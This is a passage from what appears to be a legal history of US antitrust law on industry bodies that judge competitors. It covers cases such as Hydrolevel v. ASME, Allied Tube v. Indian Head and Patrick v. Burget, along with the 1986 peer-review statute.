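Hydrolevel sued ASME, ITT and Hartford within a few months. Before the trial, it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value. M&M, by then part of ITT, settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME, whose annual operating budget was just over $12 million, went to trial and lost, and the court entered a judgment of about $7.5 million against it. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but thought the damages excessive and ordered a new calculation. After a retrial on damages, ASME settled for $4.75 million.

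Hydrolevel won without showing a boycott. Radiant had accused gas utilities of jointly refusing to supply gas for its burners, whereas Hydrolevel's customers did not want a cutoff they believed was unsafe. In 1973 a cautious lawyer might have told an industry body to publish its finding and let customers respond as they liked, but after *Hydrolevel* that advice was safe only if the finding was honest. It remained unclear how dishonest or careless a ruling must be to break the law, because by the time the case reached the Supreme Court the argument was about whether ASME was liable for what Hardin and James had done.

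### Why ASME had to pay

ASME argued that it was the victim of two volunteers who had misused their positions to help M&M, and that it had gained nothing. The trial judge gave the jury instructions that ASME had proposed, under which the society was liable only if it had ratified (approved or adopted) the two men's actions or if they had acted in its interests. The jury still found against ASME. The appeals court upheld the verdict on a broader theory, apparent authority, which neither side had briefed. In May 1982 six Supreme Court justices voted to affirm, five of them on that theory.

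Under the rule of apparent authority, an organisation that leads outsiders to believe someone speaks for it is liable for what that person says in its name. The US Supreme Court drew on ordinary cases of fraud and defamation. In one from 1929, a railway had to pay after an employee forged a shipping document to cheat a customer, even though the railway had gained nothing. The same reasoning fits T. R. Hardin's letter, since a boiler buyer in Brooklyn had reason to care about his view of time delays only because it seemed to be ASME's. ASME had let Hardin use its reputation, and one "unofficial" reply was enough to seriously damage a competitor. The Court also called ASME "an extra-governmental agency", the term it had used for the dressmakers' Guild.

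The Court refused to limit ASME's liability to conduct it had ratified, because ASME would then have a reason to know as little as possible about what its committees did. It did not matter whether ASME had benefited, since a false letter does the same harm to competition whoever its writer meant to help. Only ASME could reorganise how it answered letters, so the threat of damages would be most effective against it. Its non-profit status did not excuse it, since it earned fees, prestige and influence from its codes.

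The Court thought that most volunteers served ASME without favouring their employers, but it had evidence that a volunteer who did could be valuable to his employer. In November 1973 an M&M executive recommended that the company keep James on, citing his skill at getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of its products. The executive called this a major reason for M&M's success and put the company's market share at more than 70%.

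The Court noted that it had not been asked to condemn a good-faith code interpretation that health or safety considerations reasonably supported. This remark, which cites *Silver*, is encouraging for industry bodies but is in tension with *Professional Engineers*, where safety had been no defence. The two can probably be reconciled, because the engineers had used safety to justify reducing competition, while an honest interpretation of a boiler code gives buyers accurate information about a boiler. The Court did not spell this out, so an industry body that relied on the remark would be taking some risk.

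Burger agreed that ASME should pay but would not have adopted the new theory. He thought it was enough to hold ASME liable that it had never disavowed its members' conduct and that the jury had found it ratified that conduct.

### Powell's dissent

Justice Powell, joined by Justices White and Rehnquist, thought the new rule could ruin organisations that do a lot of good. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed it to a judgment that would destroy many non-profits. The companies that had profited from the fraud had paid $800,000 between them. Powell could find no earlier decision that imposed treble damages on anyone solely because an agent appeared to have authority. He also noted that a non-profit cannot deduct such an award as a business expense.

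Powell doubted that ASME could protect itself. Its committees consisted of volunteers who met infrequently, and a small headquarters staff could hardly control them. Review procedures would catch honest mistakes, but a member intent on fraud could forge evidence. He thought ASME would also be liable if a building employee stole stationery and gave it to M&M. He suggested that ASME might protect itself by no longer answering questions, which would leave people to learn about boiler safety from experience or from a new government bureaucracy.

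Powell also questioned whether ASME had conspired with anyone. Section 1 requires an agreement, and James and Hardin had both been working for M&M's benefit. In Powell's view, the conspiracy was between people at M&M and Hartford, and ASME was as much its victim as Hydrolevel was. The majority answered other parts of the dissent but never really explained how ASME became party to an agreement against Hydrolevel.

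The majority's reply on precautions was better. ASME had already changed its procedures because of the lawsuit, so it evidently believed precautions were possible. The majority also expected most plaintiffs to prefer suing a rich company to suing a non-profit that a jury might feel sorry for. Powell fairly replied that the plaintiff in this case had not shown that preference.

*Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability* (1982), a comment in the Washington University Law Quarterly, takes a position between the two. It calls the result just and defends making an organisation pay even when it gained nothing, because otherwise innocent outsiders bear the cost of its agents' dishonesty. It explains that apparent authority normally requires some fault by the organisation, such as putting a person in a position to deceive. That seems to dispose of the stolen stationery example, since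 ASME would not have put the thief in a position to interpret its codes. But the majority set no such limit, and the comment, like Powell, warns that unlimited liability could discourage useful work. It proposes that an organisation should escape liability if it used all reasonable means to prevent abuse.

ASME would have struggled to use that defence, because one man could answer an inquiry in its name and its own investigation had missed James's part in the affair. The defence would be a real improvement for other bodies, but the victim of a false ruling would then have to collect damages from the individuals who arranged it or from their employers. Palmer (1983) continued the debate in *Apparent Authority and Antitrust Liability*, asking whether apparent authority and antitrust law were incompatible.

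### How ASME judges now

ASME kept answering inquiries, and by 1980 it was selling subscriptions to a publication that contained all the written technical inquiries about its codes, with its replies. According to the Supreme Court, it began this after its experience with Hydrolevel. Publication seems to have made ASME more careful, because it reviewed its replies and found technical errors in a few. ASME's *Interpretations Volume 13* (1983) reprints the replies almost word for word, with revised ones where ASME had found mistakes. ASME's *BPVC Resources* shows that its interpretations of the boiler code are now online. Hydrolevel learned of Hardin's 1971 letter from a former customer, but it might have learned of it from ASME if ASME had published the letter that year.

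ASME also stopped letting a chairman issue formal interpretations alone. Its committee handbook (ASME, 2011) requires a vote of the committee, a subcommittee or a special committee, and no interest category may hold a majority of the votes. *Standards Inquiries, Interpretations and Cases* (ASME, 2024), a set of training slides, describes the current procedure. A staff secretary reviews each inquiry and may ask the sender to reword it. A committee or subcommittee can then approve an answer if the voters who don't object make up at least two-thirds of those voting and more than half of the whole body. A special committee needs at least five members, including the staff secretary, and all of them must agree. ASME tells every inquirer about the right to appeal.

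An interpretation should amount to a yes or no, and it may not introduce a new requirement. If the wording of a standard is wrong, the committee must approve a revision before it issues an interpretation that relies on the new wording. An interpretation may not approve, certify, rate or endorse any item or "proprietary device".

Hardin could not have issued a formal interpretation alone under these rules. The rules might not have stopped James, because an entire subcommittee voted to confirm part of the false letter in May 1972, while he was its chairman. The ban on judging proprietary devices would not have covered the 1971 letter, because the inquiry was about time delays in general. ASME also still lists informal responses among the ways a committee may handle an inquiry. The requirements for a balanced vote and a published answer probably protect a company like Hydrolevel better than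 the ban on judging proprietary devices does.

Some of these procedures may not have come from the lawsuit, since they are part of the rules ASME follows as a standards developer accredited by the American National Standards Institute. But ASME clearly still worries about what its volunteers say in its name. It lists separate training modules on antitrust, conflicts of interest and speaking for the society.

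ASME still judges named companies when it certifies them. It reviews whether a manufacturer that applies can meet the relevant standard, and a successful applicant may stamp its products. The manufacturer remains responsible for making sure each product complies. According to the ASME handbook, everything ASME learns about an applicant is confidential. Anyone can look up which companies hold a certificate, and ASME's *Recommended Guidelines for the Care of Power Boilers* (2023) forbids describing products from companies without one as ASME certified or approved. A company that fails to get a certificate may still lose customers who insist on the stamp. But a competitor's salesman cannot infer much from a company's absence from the list, because the company may never have applied.

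## 1985–1988: Case-by-case review, and no immunity for rigged standards votes

After *Silver*, judges disagreed about whether a fair hearing could protect an industry body that punished a competitor. In 1983 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further and held that the lack of a hearing could make the punishment illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, which involved a cooperative of stationery shops, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery and Printing Co.* (1985). Three years later the Court considered whether steel companies could lawfully pack a standards body's annual meeting to keep a plastic product out of its code.

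### A stationer loses its rebate

About 100 office supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest belonged to Northwest Wholesale Stationers, which bought and warehoused goods for them. Non-members could buy from it at the same prices, but Northwest divided its profits among its members at the end of each year in proportion to their purchases, so members effectively paid less.

Pacific Stationery had been a member since 1958. It sold to other shops as well as to the public, which made it a competitor of the cooperative. In 1974 Northwest barred its members from doing both, but let Pacific stay. In 1977 a controlling share of Pacific changed hands, and the new owners did not formally tell Northwest's directors, as the by-laws apparently required. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without giving it a warning, a reason or a chance to reply. Northwest later blamed the unreported change of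 ownership. Pacific said that everyone knew about the change, and that Northwest was punishing it for its wholesale business. The minutes of the directors' meeting did not establish the reason for the expulsion.

Pacific sued, relying almost entirely on the lack of a hearing. The trial judge found no harm to competition and ruled for Northwest. The Ninth Circuit thought Congress had permitted cooperatives to regulate themselves by exempting their rebates from a law against price discrimination. It read *Silver* as protecting such self-regulation only when the body had fair procedures. Northwest had none, so the court held that the expulsion was a group boycott and illegal per se.

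All seven justices who took part disagreed. They said the exemption for rebates covered only rebates and gave cooperatives no authority to police anyone. The antitrust laws themselves do not require a hearing, and the hearing in *Silver* had mattered only because of the securities statute. Whether an expulsion is illegal per se does not depend on the procedure used. The LPGA's argument that fair procedure excused a boycott and Pacific's argument that unfair procedure created one therefore both failed.

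### Which expulsions are still illegal per se

The Court then identified common features of its earlier boycott cases. The boycotters had often cut the victim off from a supply, facility or market that it needed to compete. They had frequently dominated their market and generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. A boycott did not need all these features to be illegal per se, but a plaintiff had to do more than call something a boycott.

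The Court held that the per se rule applies to a buying cooperative only if the plaintiff shows that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Pacific had not tried to show either. It could still buy from Northwest at the ordinary price, and the only loss in the record was its rebate, about $10,000 in its last year as a member. Pacific's sales that year were $7.6 million, more than the cooperative's $5.8 million. The Court also thought that cooperatives need rules to function, and that a rule about reporting new owners might help a cooperative judge whether its members could pay their bills.

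The ruling did not clear Northwest. The Court said it would be "more troubling" if Northwest had expelled Pacific for competing as a wholesaler, and a judge might then infer that the purpose was to hurt a competitor. But that argument belonged under the rule of reason, and the Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to review the trial judge's finding under that rule.

The test is harder to apply to a body that certifies products, because the Court wrote it for shops that buy paper together. Jane Blalock would probably still have won, since a golfer suspended by the LPGA had almost nowhere else to play for money. A safety seal could also be essential to competing. In listing its old cases, the Court described *Radiant Burners* as involving the denial of a "necessary certification", although the 1961 opinion had relied on the utilities' refusal to supply gas. That description would give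 an association reason to worry if customers insist on its seal.

### Why competitors may lobby together

The steel companies' main defence came from a dispute between railroads and truckers. After the Second World War the two industries competed for long-distance freight, and a group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to campaign for laws against heavy trucks. Byoir wrote much of the material but made it appear to come from independent citizens and civic groups. The railroads persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier loads, and 41 trucking companies and their trade association sued. The trial judge found that the railroads had set out to destroy the truckers and deceived the public, and ruled that they had broken the Sherman Act.

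The Supreme Court reversed in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Justice Black began with the settled rule that a valid act of government does not violate the Sherman Act even if it restrains trade. He reasoned that legislators in a democracy can act for the people only if the people are free to tell them what they want, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Competitors may therefore jointly ask for a law that would hurt a rival. This protection is called Noerr immunity.

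The railroads' motive did not matter, because people often seek laws that benefit them, and those with something to gain often supply information that governments need. Their deception did not matter either. Black agreed that the fake citizens' groups, a technique the truckers had also used, fell short of ordinary ethical standards, but he thought the Sherman Act regulated business, not politics. The immunity also covered the damage to the truckers' reputation among their customers, because it was a side effect of the campaign.

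Immunity does not extend to a "sham", in which a company uses government processes only to harass a competitor, not to get the government to act. In *California Motor Transport* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court refused immunity to trucking companies accused of opposing every application their competitors made for operating rights, whatever its merits.

### Steel fills the hall

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private body whose members include manufacturers, unions, insurers, firefighters and public officials. It publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. By the late 1980s, 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code word for word, and 19 other states had adopted it with minor changes. Testing laboratories normally would not list an electrical product that did not meet the code, and many inspectors and contractors would not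 use one.

The code covers conduit, the hollow tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all conduit was steel. A company called Indian Head had begun to sell a flexible plastic version through its Carlon division, and said it cost less to install and was less likely to short-circuit than steel. But there was a scientific basis for fearing that it would give off poisonous fumes if a tall building caught fire.

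Judge Lumbard's appeals court opinion in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987) gives the fullest account of the case. Carlon asked the NFPA to approve plastic conduit in September 1978. The request went to an expert panel on which no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats. The panel first rejected the request, but approved it in December 1979 after Carlon produced more evidence and demonstrated the product. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980.

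Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to bring as many voters as possible. It signed up 155 people as NFPA members, including staff from two divisions that sold nothing electrical and the wife of its national sales director. The steel interests recruited 230 people in all and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and expenses. Carlon did not learn until around 18 April that opponents could propose from the floor to send its product back to the panel. By then it was too late to recruit its own voters, because the NFPA required 30 days of membership before voting. Carlon did ask other groups for support, including the plastics industry and an association of fire marshals.

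Allied seated its recruits according to a chart and appointed leaders who used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against plastic conduit. The members voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back. Without the 230 recruits, the motion would have failed by more than 200 votes. Allied kept its people in their seats until two in the morning, when the meeting approved the rest of the code. Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which replied that Allied had circumvented the rules but had not violated them.

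Indian Head sued in October 1981. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the NFPA's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it decided, under the rule of reason, that Allied had subverted the NFPA's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million for lost profits, which trebling would raise to $11.4 million. The award covered only the sales Indian Head lost because of the stigma of being left out of the code, not the harm done when governments wrote the code into law. The NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987.

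### Why the NFPA was not a legislature

The trial judge threw out the verdict. He considered the NFPA "akin to a legislature" because so many legislatures copied its code, and thought Allied had simply lobbied it. The appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

Allied could point out that the NFPA had never claimed to be neutral. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, the justices heard that NFPA members openly represented interest groups and, by the NFPA's own description, could choose delegates and tell them how to vote. If Allied could fill a public meeting with supporters before a town council voted on conduit, it was unclear why it could not do the same at the NFPA.

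The Court answered that no government had given the NFPA any official authority, and that many of its voters stood to gain from keeping a competitor out. Courts presume that a government acts in the public interest and that a private party acts in its own. Lumbard had added that voters can remove legislators who serve them badly, while nobody outside a private body can hold it to account. He also warned that courts that treated such bodies as legislatures would have to decide how many governments must adopt a code, and how closely, before the body that wrote it counted as a lawmaker.

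Allied's second, stronger argument was that even if the NFPA was private, the most effective way to influence state and local electrical laws was to influence the code they copied. The Court accepted that Allied had genuinely wanted to affect legislation and that its claim had "some force". But it thought Allied's version of the immunity would protect far too much. Competitors could fix a price and say they were proposing it to a regulator, or jointly cut production and say they were drawing attention to their industry's troubles. The Court noted that bribery may also be an effective way to influence officials, and nobody thinks it deserves protection.

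The Court therefore looked at where Allied had acted and what it had done. Partisanship is normal in politics, but antitrust law tolerates standard-setting among competitors only on the understanding that it will be nonpartisan. The NFPA's members included makers, distributors and users of conduit, so when they agreed to leave a product out of the code, they were in part agreeing not to trade in it. The Court said that safety standards can still be good for competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and if the procedures stop members with an economic interest from biasing the result. Following the rules is not enough if they lack that safeguard. Allied's lawyer conceded that Allied would have had no immunity if the NFPA's rules had given the steel companies a veto.

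The NFPA's expert panel, which limited the representation of any one interest, was a good safeguard, but a few hundred people at the annual meeting could override it. The Court held only that a company with an economic interest has no immunity when it exercises decision-making authority over a private body's product standard, at least if the body's members include market participants. It described the case as close to the line. It declined to set out when a biased standard breaks the law, and it did not say what the NFPA should have done instead.

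### Would companies stop helping to write codes?

Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought the decision would damage the standards bodies whose integrity it was meant to protect. More than 400 private bodies were writing standards, and governments relied on them because their members understood the products from making, selling and using them. White expected companies to hesitate before telling such a body that a competitor's product was dangerous. He argued that if Allied had recruited nobody and had only persuaded the NFPA in good faith that plastic conduit was hazardous, Indian Head would have lost the same sales and could have brought the same suit. A jury would then have decided whether plastic conduit was safe, with treble damages at stake.

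The majority replied that it was denying immunity to companies that make the decision, and that trying to persuade an independent body was different. The two federal antitrust agencies had already made a similar point to the appeals court. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, by Ginsburg, Cannon and colleagues, said that giving a standards body accurate technical information about the dangers of a competitor's product would generally be lawful under the rule of reason.

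White was right that the holding reached well beyond packed meetings, because many standards bodies let interested members vote. But a company without immunity can still win under the rule of reason. White's main objection was that an honest company might have to pay for a trial to clear itself, and the majority had no good answer. Rehnquist, who had dissented with White in *Hydrolevel* and was now Chief Justice, joined the majority.

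### One competitor on a subcommittee

Allied needed 230 people to win its vote, but Howard Robbins, the president of Joor Manufacturing, won his with one seat on a subcommittee. Joor made steel tanks for storing petrol and other hazardous liquids underground. Its competitor Sessions Tank Liners repaired leaking tanks in the ground by cutting them open and coating the inside with epoxy. The repair cost about as much as a new tank, but the owner didn't have to pay to dig up the old one.

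The Western Fire Chiefs Association wrote a model fire code that many western towns adopted or enforced. Only public officials could vote in the association, but its subcommittees included people from industry. In December 1979 Robbins volunteered for the subcommittee revising the rules on flammable liquids. *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Mfg., Inc.* (Pfaelzer, 1991) describes the subcommittee's last meeting, on 17 March 1981. Robbins had sent the members a letter attacking tank lining. Sessions had not seen the letter when its representatives gave a short presentation and left. Robbins then told the subcommittee that lining would void a tank's safety label from Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company. He knew this was false, because the label certifies a tank only as it leaves the factory.

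The other members knew that Robbins sold new tanks, but they regarded him as their technical expert. About an hour after the subject first came up, they voted unanimously for his proposal to require owners to remove leaking tanks from the ground. The association approved it that August with little or no discussion. Robbins had already written to fire officials and customer groups about the subcommittee's decision, and many officials began to refuse Sessions the permits it needed.

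Sessions sued in 1984, and the case moved between trial and appellate courts for a decade. The Ninth Circuit's first decision, *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* (Sneed, 1987), extended Noerr immunity to honest lobbying of private code-writing bodies and left courts to address abuses through the sham exception. White preferred this approach in his *Allied Tube* dissent. The Supreme Court set the decision aside after *Allied Tube*, and Sneed returned the case to the trial court in July 1988.

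After a trial without a jury, Judge Pfaelzer found for Sessions. In her view the fire chiefs' approval was a rubber stamp, so Robbins had in effect set the standard himself. She gave his safety argument little weight, citing *Professional Engineers*, and added that requiring tests of a tank's strength would have protected the public without banning lining. She awarded $1,160,606, trebled to $3,481,818, plus $859,844 in lawyers' fees. Sessions had sued only Joor, but she wrote that the subcommittee members who voted for the ban could clearly have been liable too, because they knew of Robbins's interest and that nobody had ensured an objective discussion.

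Joor argued that fire officials had caused the harm by refusing permits. Pfaelzer replied that the officials had relied on what they took to be an unbiased decision, so their refusals did not excuse the man who had rigged it. The Ninth Circuit reversed her 2–1. Canby (1994) pointed out in *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* that Indian Head had recovered only for sales it lost where plastic conduit was still legal. Sessions had not identified any customer who turned it away where officials still allowed lining. All its proven losses came from government decisions, and Joor was immune from liability for those even though Robbins had lied. Canby wrote that a contrary ruling would require courts to examine officials' decisions and determine what had actually persuaded them.

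This reasoning fits *Noerr*, which had also protected deception, but it has awkward results. A victim can recover treble damages if a biased private ruling scares off customers, but if officials trust the ruling enough to enforce it, the victim may lose its whole business in their towns and recover nothing from the competitor responsible. Canby answered that officials, unlike private competitors, are accountable for what they do. Sessions got some political help when California passed laws in 1982 and 1983 that allowed tank lining under certain conditions, but its business did not recover.

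### What the Court's two cases ask of a body that judges a competitor

The two Supreme Court decisions seem to disagree about procedure because they involved different problems. The justices declined to condemn Northwest for giving Pacific no hearing. Allied followed every NFPA rule and still had to pay damages, because the problem there was who did the judging. If the boiler society let Marsh speak for an hour and then left the decision to the makers of one-step valves, the hearing would do little to show that the ruling was honest. A panel with nothing to gain would be better evidence, even if it worked only from documents. Most bodies would be wise to provide both a hearing and a disinterested panel, since a competitor expelled without explanation will naturally suspect a hidden motive and can try to prove one under *Northwest*.

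The society's power would also matter. If its members built nine out of ten boilers and a valve maker needed membership or the society's approval, expelling Marsh could meet the *Northwest* test. A small society whose approval mattered to few buyers would be at much less risk, since it would probably face only the rule of reason.

A joint refusal to buy Marsh's valves would still be the riskiest step. *Allied Tube* notes, citing the gas burner and dressmakers' cases, that courts scrutinize joint efforts to enforce a private standard more closely than an agreement on the standard alone. But the boiler makers could jointly ask the state legislature to ban the valves, and Noerr immunity would protect them even if their main aim was to get rid of Marsh.

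## 1986–2015: Congress and the courts protect some ways of judging competitors

Doctors had complained that the risk of being sued discouraged them from judging other doctors, and Congress gave them some protection in 1986. Justice White later raised a similar concern about companies, which he expected to keep quiet about a competitor's dangerous product if speaking up could lead to a jury trial. Between 1986 and 2004, two appeals courts decided that an industry body could criticise a product, or withhold its seal of approval, as long as nobody had to act on its opinion. Congress gave standards bodies a weaker form of protection in 2004.

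### A surgeon in a town with one hospital

Hospitals depend on peer review, in which doctors judge whether a colleague's work is good enough. A doctor who fails the review can lose hospital privileges, the right to treat patients at that hospital. Justice Marshall described one such review in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988).

Astoria, Oregon, had about 10,000 people and one hospital. Most of the hospital's staff doctors were partners or employees of a private group practice, the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, went to work for the Clinic in 1972. A year later the partners invited him to become a partner, but he declined and started a competing practice. His lawyer later told the Supreme Court at oral argument that three-quarters of the physicians in the area were associated with the Clinic.

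The Clinic's doctors sent Patrick almost no patients after that. Instead they referred patients to surgeons up to 50 miles away, even though the Clinic at times had no general surgeon of its own. They often refused to give opinions on his patients, and the Clinic's surgeons would not provide backup cover for him. They then criticised him for working without outside consultations or adequate backup.

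In 1979 a Clinic partner, Gary Boelling, complained that Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who had then left the patient unattended. The hospital's executive committee sent the complaint and some other cases to the state's Board of Medical Examiners. Another Clinic partner chaired the Board's investigating committee and drafted a letter of reprimand. The Board issued the letter but withdrew the entire letter after Patrick went to court.

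Two years later a Clinic surgeon asked the hospital to review Patrick's privileges, and the executive committee recommended ending them. Patrick demanded a hearing. Boelling chaired the five-member panel, whose members refused to testify about any personal bias against Patrick. He resigned before the panel decided.

A hospital should look into an unattended patient. But Patrick sued the Clinic's partners, and the judge told the jury that it could find for him only if the partners had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. The jury found for him and put his loss at $650,000, which was trebled to $1.95 million. The Ninth Circuit agreed that there was substantial evidence of bad faith and called the doctors' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional", but it overturned the award because it thought Oregon's involvement in peer review made the doctors immune.

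This protection, state-action immunity, comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which a raisin producer challenged a California scheme that restricted competition among food producers. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states themselves. Later cases extended the immunity to private parties who carry out a state's clearly expressed policy of restricting competition, provided the state actively supervises what they do.

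All eight justices who took part in Patrick's case held that Oregon had not supervised the doctors. Supervision required state officials to have and use the power to review particular decisions and reverse those that did not fit state policy. Oregon required hospitals to have peer review procedures and could punish a hospital that had none. But no official could overturn a hospital's decision to remove a doctor. The Board of Medical Examiners could revoke a doctor's licence but could not restore hospital privileges. If the state courts reviewed such decisions at all, they would check only that the procedure was reasonable and that some evidence supported the result.

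The Clinic's partners also warned that doctors would not take part openly in peer review if they might be sued for it. Marshall answered that this was an objection to applying antitrust law to medicine and should be taken to Congress. Congress had already acted on this concern, but too late to help the partners.

### What doctors must do to be safe from damages

The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, in the U.S. Code (2021), protects a hospital or medical society from damages when it reviews a doctor's competence or conduct. It also protects the people who sit on the review panel, work for it or help it. The protection applies only if the reviewers reasonably believed they were furthering good care, made a reasonable effort to get the facts, gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing or other fair procedure, and reasonably believed the facts justified their action. Courts presume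 the reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor who sues proves otherwise.

Congress also described a hearing that automatically counts as adequate. The doctor gets written reasons and at least 30 days to ask for a hearing, then at least 30 days' notice of its date. An arbitrator whom both sides accept may hear the case, or the hospital may appoint a hearing officer or panel, but nobody it appoints may be in direct economic competition with the doctor. The doctor may bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and receive a written decision with reasons. A hospital that departs from this model can still argue that its procedure was fair. Hospitals can also suspend a dangerous doctor immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

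Boelling's panel would not have met the model. Its chair was a partner in a rival practice, and its members would not discuss their bias. A year before the Act, the Supreme Court had held in the stationers' case that the antitrust laws do not require a hearing. Congress did not change that rule, but it gave reviewers a good reason to hold a hearing.

The Act blocks only damages, so a doctor can still ask a court to restore lost privileges. The federal government and state attorneys general can also still sue. Witnesses lose their protection if they knowingly give false information. A similar law for fire codes would therefore not have protected Howard Robbins, who knowingly gave a subcommittee false information about his competitor's tank linings.

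Congress also did not protect reviews that are mainly about a doctor's fees, advertising or other ways of attracting business. A medical society gets no protection for five years after the FTC or a court finds that it restricted health practitioners through an anticompetitive practice. A hospital that substantially fails to report its disciplinary actions as the Act requires can lose its protection for three years. One of Congress's aims was to stop incompetent doctors from moving to states where nobody knew their record.

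The Act covers reviews of physicians and dentists. Engineers, golfers and boiler makers who judge one another get nothing from it.

### Was the fear of being sued justified?

Congress found that the threat of treble damages "unreasonably discourages physicians from participating in effective professional peer review". It gave no figures for how many doctors had refused to serve or how many reviews hospitals had dropped. *Patrick v. Burget*, an article in the DePaul Law Review, reported that antitrust suits over hospital privileges were becoming more common, but that the doctors who brought them had mostly lost.

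Reviewers therefore had more reason to fear being sued than losing, but that fear could still deter them. A surgeon gains little from reviewing a colleague, so even a small risk of sharing a $1.95 million judgment is not worth taking. A reviewer who wins may also have spent years in court. But the jury in Astoria had found a deliberate attempt to hurt a competitor, so the verdict should not have frightened an honest panel very much.

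Oregon hospitals had to have peer review procedures, so doctors' fear could hardly have ended peer review there, though it could have kept good people off the panels or made reviewers lenient. The fear also seems to have outlasted some of the danger. The textbook *Law and the Physician* (1993) reported that many physicians worried that the Supreme Court's decision would cripple peer review, although the 1986 Act protected properly conducted reviews with or without state supervision.

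### A warning that nobody had to obey

Some industry bodies avoided antitrust liability by doing less. In 1980 the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the largest association of eye doctors, issued a press release calling radial keratotomy "experimental". This operation corrected short sight by making shallow cuts in the cornea so that it healed flatter. American surgeons had been performing it only since 1978, and an earlier operation in Japan had caused serious eye damage about ten years later, so there was good reason to want long-term evidence. The Academy endorsed a federal advisory council's earlier view that the operation was experimental, and urged patients, doctors and hospitals to be cautious until researchers knew more.

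Eight ophthalmologists sued the American Academy of Ophthalmology under Section 1, claiming that conservative practitioners and professors controlled it and were holding back a newer treatment. A jury found for the Academy after a month-long trial. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), Judge Easterbrook wrote for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, that the case should never have gone to trial. He began, "There can be no restraint of trade without a restraint", and found no restraint in the Academy's conduct.

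The Academy had not told its more than 9,400 members to stop performing the operation or to avoid surgeons who did. It had disciplined nobody and had no authority over hospitals or insurers. The surgeons admitted that hospitals still let them operate and that many insurers still paid. One performed 1,181 of the operations in 1982 and 1,314 in 1983. The surgeons thought they would have had more patients without the press release, but Easterbrook replied that they had no right to customers' favour. He saw competitors' criticism of one another's products as part of competition.

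The surgeons also had evidence of hostility. The Academy's president had wanted to stop the operation from spreading and had called Ronald Schachar, one of the eight, "impudent and idiotic". The surgeons also thought that the committee behind the recommendation, which dealt with eye banks, was unqualified to make it. Easterbrook considered all this irrelevant, because dislike is not illegal if it does not harm competition, and antitrust law did not oblige the Academy to study the operation before commenting on it.

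Part of this reasoning depends on the number of competitors. Easterbrook thought that a setback to any one eye doctor could not reduce the supply of treatment, because thousands of others were in practice and would step in. That argument would be much weaker in an industry with five or six producers. The Academy had also criticised a type of operation, not a named surgeon, although Easterbrook did not rely on this.

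Easterbrook wrote that if an association's statement is false or misleading, the remedy is "not antitrust litigation but more speech". This is his broadest statement and the hardest to reconcile with earlier cases. ASME's letter about fuel cutoffs was misleading too, and ASME had to pay damages. Easterbrook classed that case, and the one about plastic conduit, with those in which the association had some means of enforcement, but he did not say what it was. His classification is plausible for ASME, because most states had written its code into law. The plastic conduit maker, however, had recovered only for sales it lost through the stigma of being left out of the code, which looks much like losing favour with customers. An association that knew its statement was false would be unwise to rely on *Schachar*, especially outside the three states where the Seventh Circuit's decisions are binding.

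The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association for the American oil industry, had won a similar case a year earlier in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a maker of oil well equipment said that the Institute had shut it out of the market by delaying the certification of some of its products. According to a 1983 trial court opinion in the case, the company had also accused three other companies of conspiring with the Institute to discourage sales of Consolidated's equipment.

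The Fifth Circuit ruled for the Institute. Easterbrook summarised the decision as holding that an association can give or withhold a seal of approval without violating the antitrust laws, as long as it does not constrain anyone to follow its recommendations. The Supreme Court's gas burner case fits this rule, because Radiant had alleged that utilities refused to supply gas to burners without the seal. Marsh, the valve maker in the earlier example, would probably lose if the boiler society only withheld its stamp, but might win if the members then agreed to buy only stamped valves.

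### Smaller damages for standards bodies

An industry body that only gave advice might still be sued. Congress had dealt with a similar problem for companies that do research together. In 1984 it passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and in 1993 it extended the law to joint production. Companies can disclose a joint venture to the Justice Department and the FTC before anyone sues. According to the FTC, a plaintiff who later wins a case over what they disclosed recovers only actual damages, interest and reasonable lawyers' fees, instead of treble damages. Courts must also judge the venture under the rule of reason.

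In 1993 Congress found that the antitrust laws "may have been mistakenly perceived" by companies as obstacles to useful joint ventures, and that clarifying the law would help. It changed the law partly to correct this misunderstanding.

The research law protects joint experiments, testing and exchanges of research information, but not agreements that restrict what members produce outside the venture or, in most cases, what other research they do. The boiler makers could therefore test valves in a shared laboratory and limit any damages they might owe by notifying the government. If they also agreed to stop developing two-step valves in the meantime, ordinary antitrust law would apply to that agreement.

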